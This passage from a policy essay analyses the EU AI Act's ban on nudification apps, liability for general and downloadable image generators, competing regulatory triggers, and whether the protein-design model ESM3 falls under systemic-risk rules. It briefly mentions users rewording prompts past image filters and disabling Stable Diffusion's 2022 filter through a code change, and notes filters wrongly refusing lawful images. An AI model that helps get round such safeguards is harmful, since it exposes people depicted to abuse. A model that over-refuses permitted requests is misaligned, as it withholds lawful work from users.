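|---|---|---|---|
| Is the prohibited material its purpose? | Yes | No | No |
| Can users get it repeatedly without technical changes? | Yes | Only if reworded prompts get past the filters | Depends on the training data and on any filter in the download |
| Do its safeguards matter? | No | Yes, including how the provider responds to reports | Yes, but few of them still work after the download |
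| Who breaks the ban? | The provider, and deployers who use it for this purpose | Deployers who do this on purpose, and the provider if the filters are inadequate | Whoever removes the safeguards and supplies the result, and perhaps the developer if there were none |

The law applies most easily to the app, but the app's provider is often the hardest to reach. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" such deepfakes. Only eight, all women, had manipulated images still online. Another 22 appeared on what the researchers call gateway sites, which put a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's portrait or biography. A gateway site that only links to a tool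 doesn't generate anything, so it is probably not the provider of an AI system. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover such sites.

Most of the sites they studied are small, and many operate from outside the EU. Small operators also face smaller fines. The maximum is normally €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. An operator with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, which may be less than its profit. An order to withdraw its app would hurt it more, if an authority could enforce one.

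The Commission has therefore also turned to the companies that lead users to these apps. According to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, on the ban's first day it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the apps from spreading. It made the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

For a general image generator, the provider's legal position depends on its filters. Köver notes that companies such as OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of a person, but that users can get round the blocks. Rewording a prompt is not a technical modification, so a filter that often fails against reworded prompts is probably inadequate. The provider's position is much better if it records such failures and fixes them quickly. Köver adds that, for general generators, the ban applies only to the part that produces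 the prohibited content. The article refers to the whole system, but a provider could presumably comply by switching off image generation and leaving the chatbot running.

Downloadable models are the least settled case. The ban covers AI systems, and a model is only one component of a system, so a developer that publishes only the model may fall outside it. A developer that adds an interface is the provider of a system, but it can't monitor prompts or correct misuse on other people's computers. Removing nude pictures from the training data still helps after a download, because a model that has seen few of them is worse at making them. A separate filter may not work after a download, because users may be able to switch it off. They could do this to the filter that came with the image model Stable Diffusion in 2022 by making a small change to the code.

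It matters to open developers whether that change would be a "significant" technical modification, a term the Act does not define. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, whose April 2026 paper Köver summarises, warned against making these developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others, fearing that this would stifle independent research and leave the market to a few large corporations. Köver thinks the law already deals with this objection, because anyone who deliberately removes the safeguards is responsible for the result as a new system. That protects the original developer, but it helps a victim only if an authority can find whoever removed them. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

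### Uses, models or companies

The ban is easier to justify than a similar rule for most other AI harms, and the reasons are central to a longer argument about what AI law should regulate.

Those who want to regulate uses argue that harm depends on context, an argument the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster. The danger comes from the link in the email and the person who receives it, and an email service can check the link. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. They also point out that determined attackers will find a model without safeguards.

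In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models, objecting that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a financial stake in AI developers, has also urged lawmakers to punish harmful uses and leave model development alone.

The case for regulating capability starts from harmful purposes that nobody will declare, such as building a weapon. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives three reasons to act before release: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and the abilities can spread quickly through theft, copying or open publication. A law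 that applies only after a harmful use may therefore come too late.

Supporters of the image ban have made the same argument about prevention. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led the Parliament's work on the ban, said victims had until now been left to seek a remedy after discovering an image. "Now we are stopping it at source," he said. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". Shultz and colleagues provide some evidence for this, having found that search results still listed some politicians' names on a deepfake site almost four months after authorities had seized it.

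Yet their own recommendations partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, because they include duties for app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars, none of which controls a model. The evidence on nudification supports acting on both models and these intermediaries, since filters at the large generators stop casual users, and pressure on payments and hosting reaches operators who would never install a filter.

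The argument from context is also weaker for these images than for emails. The generator receives the portrait and the request to undress the person, which together contain most of the information needed to identify the harm. They don't show whether the person has consented, but the generator can refuse until somebody proves it. A manager's request to a general assistant to compare twelve employees contains no similar sign of harm.

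A third group would regulate companies, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their trigger would be a fact about the developer, such as its spending on AI research and development. The duties would cover the company's risk management in general, including its internal use of models before release. They argue that a single model's training compute is an unreliable guide, partly because developers now gain much of a model's ability in other ways.

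California's expert working group on frontier AI, also reporting in June 2025, concluded that generic thresholds based on the developer are generally undesirable at present. Among measures of cost, it preferred training compute, combined with other measures. Its disagreement with a trigger based on AI spending is smaller than it looks, because AI spending is a more specific measure than a company's total size. Several US states have since passed frontier laws that use both compute and revenue to decide which developers face the heaviest duties.

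Regulating large companies suits risks that only well-funded laboratories can create. It would do nothing about a nudification app run by a handful of people, and little about a small laboratory whose specialised model has one dangerous ability. In his veto message, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered.

### ESM3, a model that most triggers miss

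ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, is a specialised model of this kind that designs proteins. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to look for vaccines and treatments, but it might also help somebody design a biological weapon. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

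The high-risk rules don't apply to ESM3, because protein design is not on the Annex III list and nobody sells ESM3 for weapons. The duties to assess and reduce the risk of biological weapons apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. ESM3 would first have to count as general-purpose, and Qureshi and colleagues find the Act ambiguous on whether it does.

ESM3 predicts structures, annotates functions and designs new proteins, but these tasks are all within biology, so it may not count as general. One recital treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained in a certain way on large amounts of data. This favours including ESM3, whose smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters. The next recital's typical examples are models that work with text, audio, images or video.

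The Commission's 2025 guidelines point towards leaving ESM3 out. Their criterion covers language, text-to-image and text-to-video output, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. Their examples of excluded models also include those trained specifically to model physical systems. But they call for a case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could still decide otherwise.

Compute is a further obstacle to including ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues give its training compute as about 10^24 operations, above the entrance yardstick of 10^23 but about a tenth of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. They seem to be mistaken in attributing this figure to the smallest version, which anybody can download, because EvolutionaryScale reported it for the largest version, with 98 billion parameters. A common estimate multiplies parameters by training tokens (the small units of data a model learns from) and then by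 six. For the smallest version's 1.4 billion parameters and the paper's 771 billion tokens, this gives about 6.5 × 10^21, less than a tenth of the entrance yardstick. Correcting the error strengthens the paper's main point, since the version that is easiest to obtain would fail the compute test as well as the language test.

The Commission's power to designate smaller models as posing systemic risk may not help either. The criteria in Annex XIII mention biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that lawmakers had such models in mind. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it would first have to decide that a model confined to proteins is general enough.

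How much this gap matters depends on how dangerous ESM3 is, which is disputed. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call this judgement subjective and did no experiments. They also report the opposing view of Peppin and colleagues (2025), who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger.

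Modest help at several steps of an attack could still matter. An attacker with a one in ten chance at each of seven independent steps would have a one in ten million chance of completing them all. A tool that doubled the chance at four of those steps would raise the overall chance sixteenfold, to about one in 600,000. Each attacker would still be unlikely to succeed, and the real probabilities are unknown.

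The image ban's structure would be hard to copy here. A filter can often recognise a nude picture, but a harmful protein may look much like a harmless one, and the same protein may be useful for both a vaccine and a weapon. Some safeguards are still possible. Qureshi and colleagues note that EvolutionaryScale offers the larger versions only through a filtered online service. The company also said it had removed data on viruses and certain dangerous agents before training the open version. A rule could require such precautions from any developer whose model handles biological sequences, whether or not the model is general.

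### Comparing the designs

| Trigger | How clear is it? | How can someone evade it? | Who pays for compliance? | Who has the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose, as in the high-risk rules | Clear for a CV sorter, unclear for a general assistant | Exclude the use in every document | Sellers of products for listed uses | Mainly the provider |
| Actual use, as in Colorado | Clear to those who saw the decision, unclear to outsiders | Deny that the output mattered | Every organisation that uses AI for such decisions | Mainly the deployer |
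| Training compute | Clear, since it is a number | Train a smaller or more specialised model | A few large developers | The model's provider |
| Company size or spending | Clear from the accounts | Work through a small, separate firm | A few large companies | The company |
| Purpose, or capability without safeguards, as in the image ban | Clear for an undressing app, unclear for a filter that sometimes fails | Operate anonymously abroad, or strip an open model | Every provider of a system that could readily make the images | The provider, and the deployer for its own purpose |

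The image ban targets the harm much more directly than a trigger based on compute or company size, but it requires more judgement. An authority has to test the generator, find out what competitors' filters can do and decide how many failures are too many. It will have to repeat this as models and filters change.

The image ban also burdens a wider group. A start-up with a general image generator needs filters and a way to handle reports, just as a large company does. People who make lawful images are also affected when a filter refuses them. The recital protects virtual fitting rooms and medical simulations, for example, but a cautious provider may block them anyway, because it loses only a little goodwill by wrongly refusing a picture, while a prohibited one could cost it 7% of its turnover.

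Lawmakers could try the same structure on hiring. A general assistant would be high-risk if its purpose included ranking job applicants, or if it would foreseeably rank them on request and lacked adequate safeguards. This would close the gap paragraph 12 leaves open, where a vendor can exclude hiring in its documents while its assistant still ranks applicants for anyone who asks.

But ranking people is usually lawful, unlike digitally undressing them. A filter that refused to rank people would hinder sports coaches, prize juries and employers that had met all their duties. It would work better for the assistant to ask a question than to refuse. When the personnel officer uploads 200 CVs, it could ask whether they belong to job applicants, warn her that the employer has legal duties if they do, and record her answer. The vendor would then be responsible for asking and the employer for answering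 truthfully, though an officer in a hurry might click through the warning without reading it.
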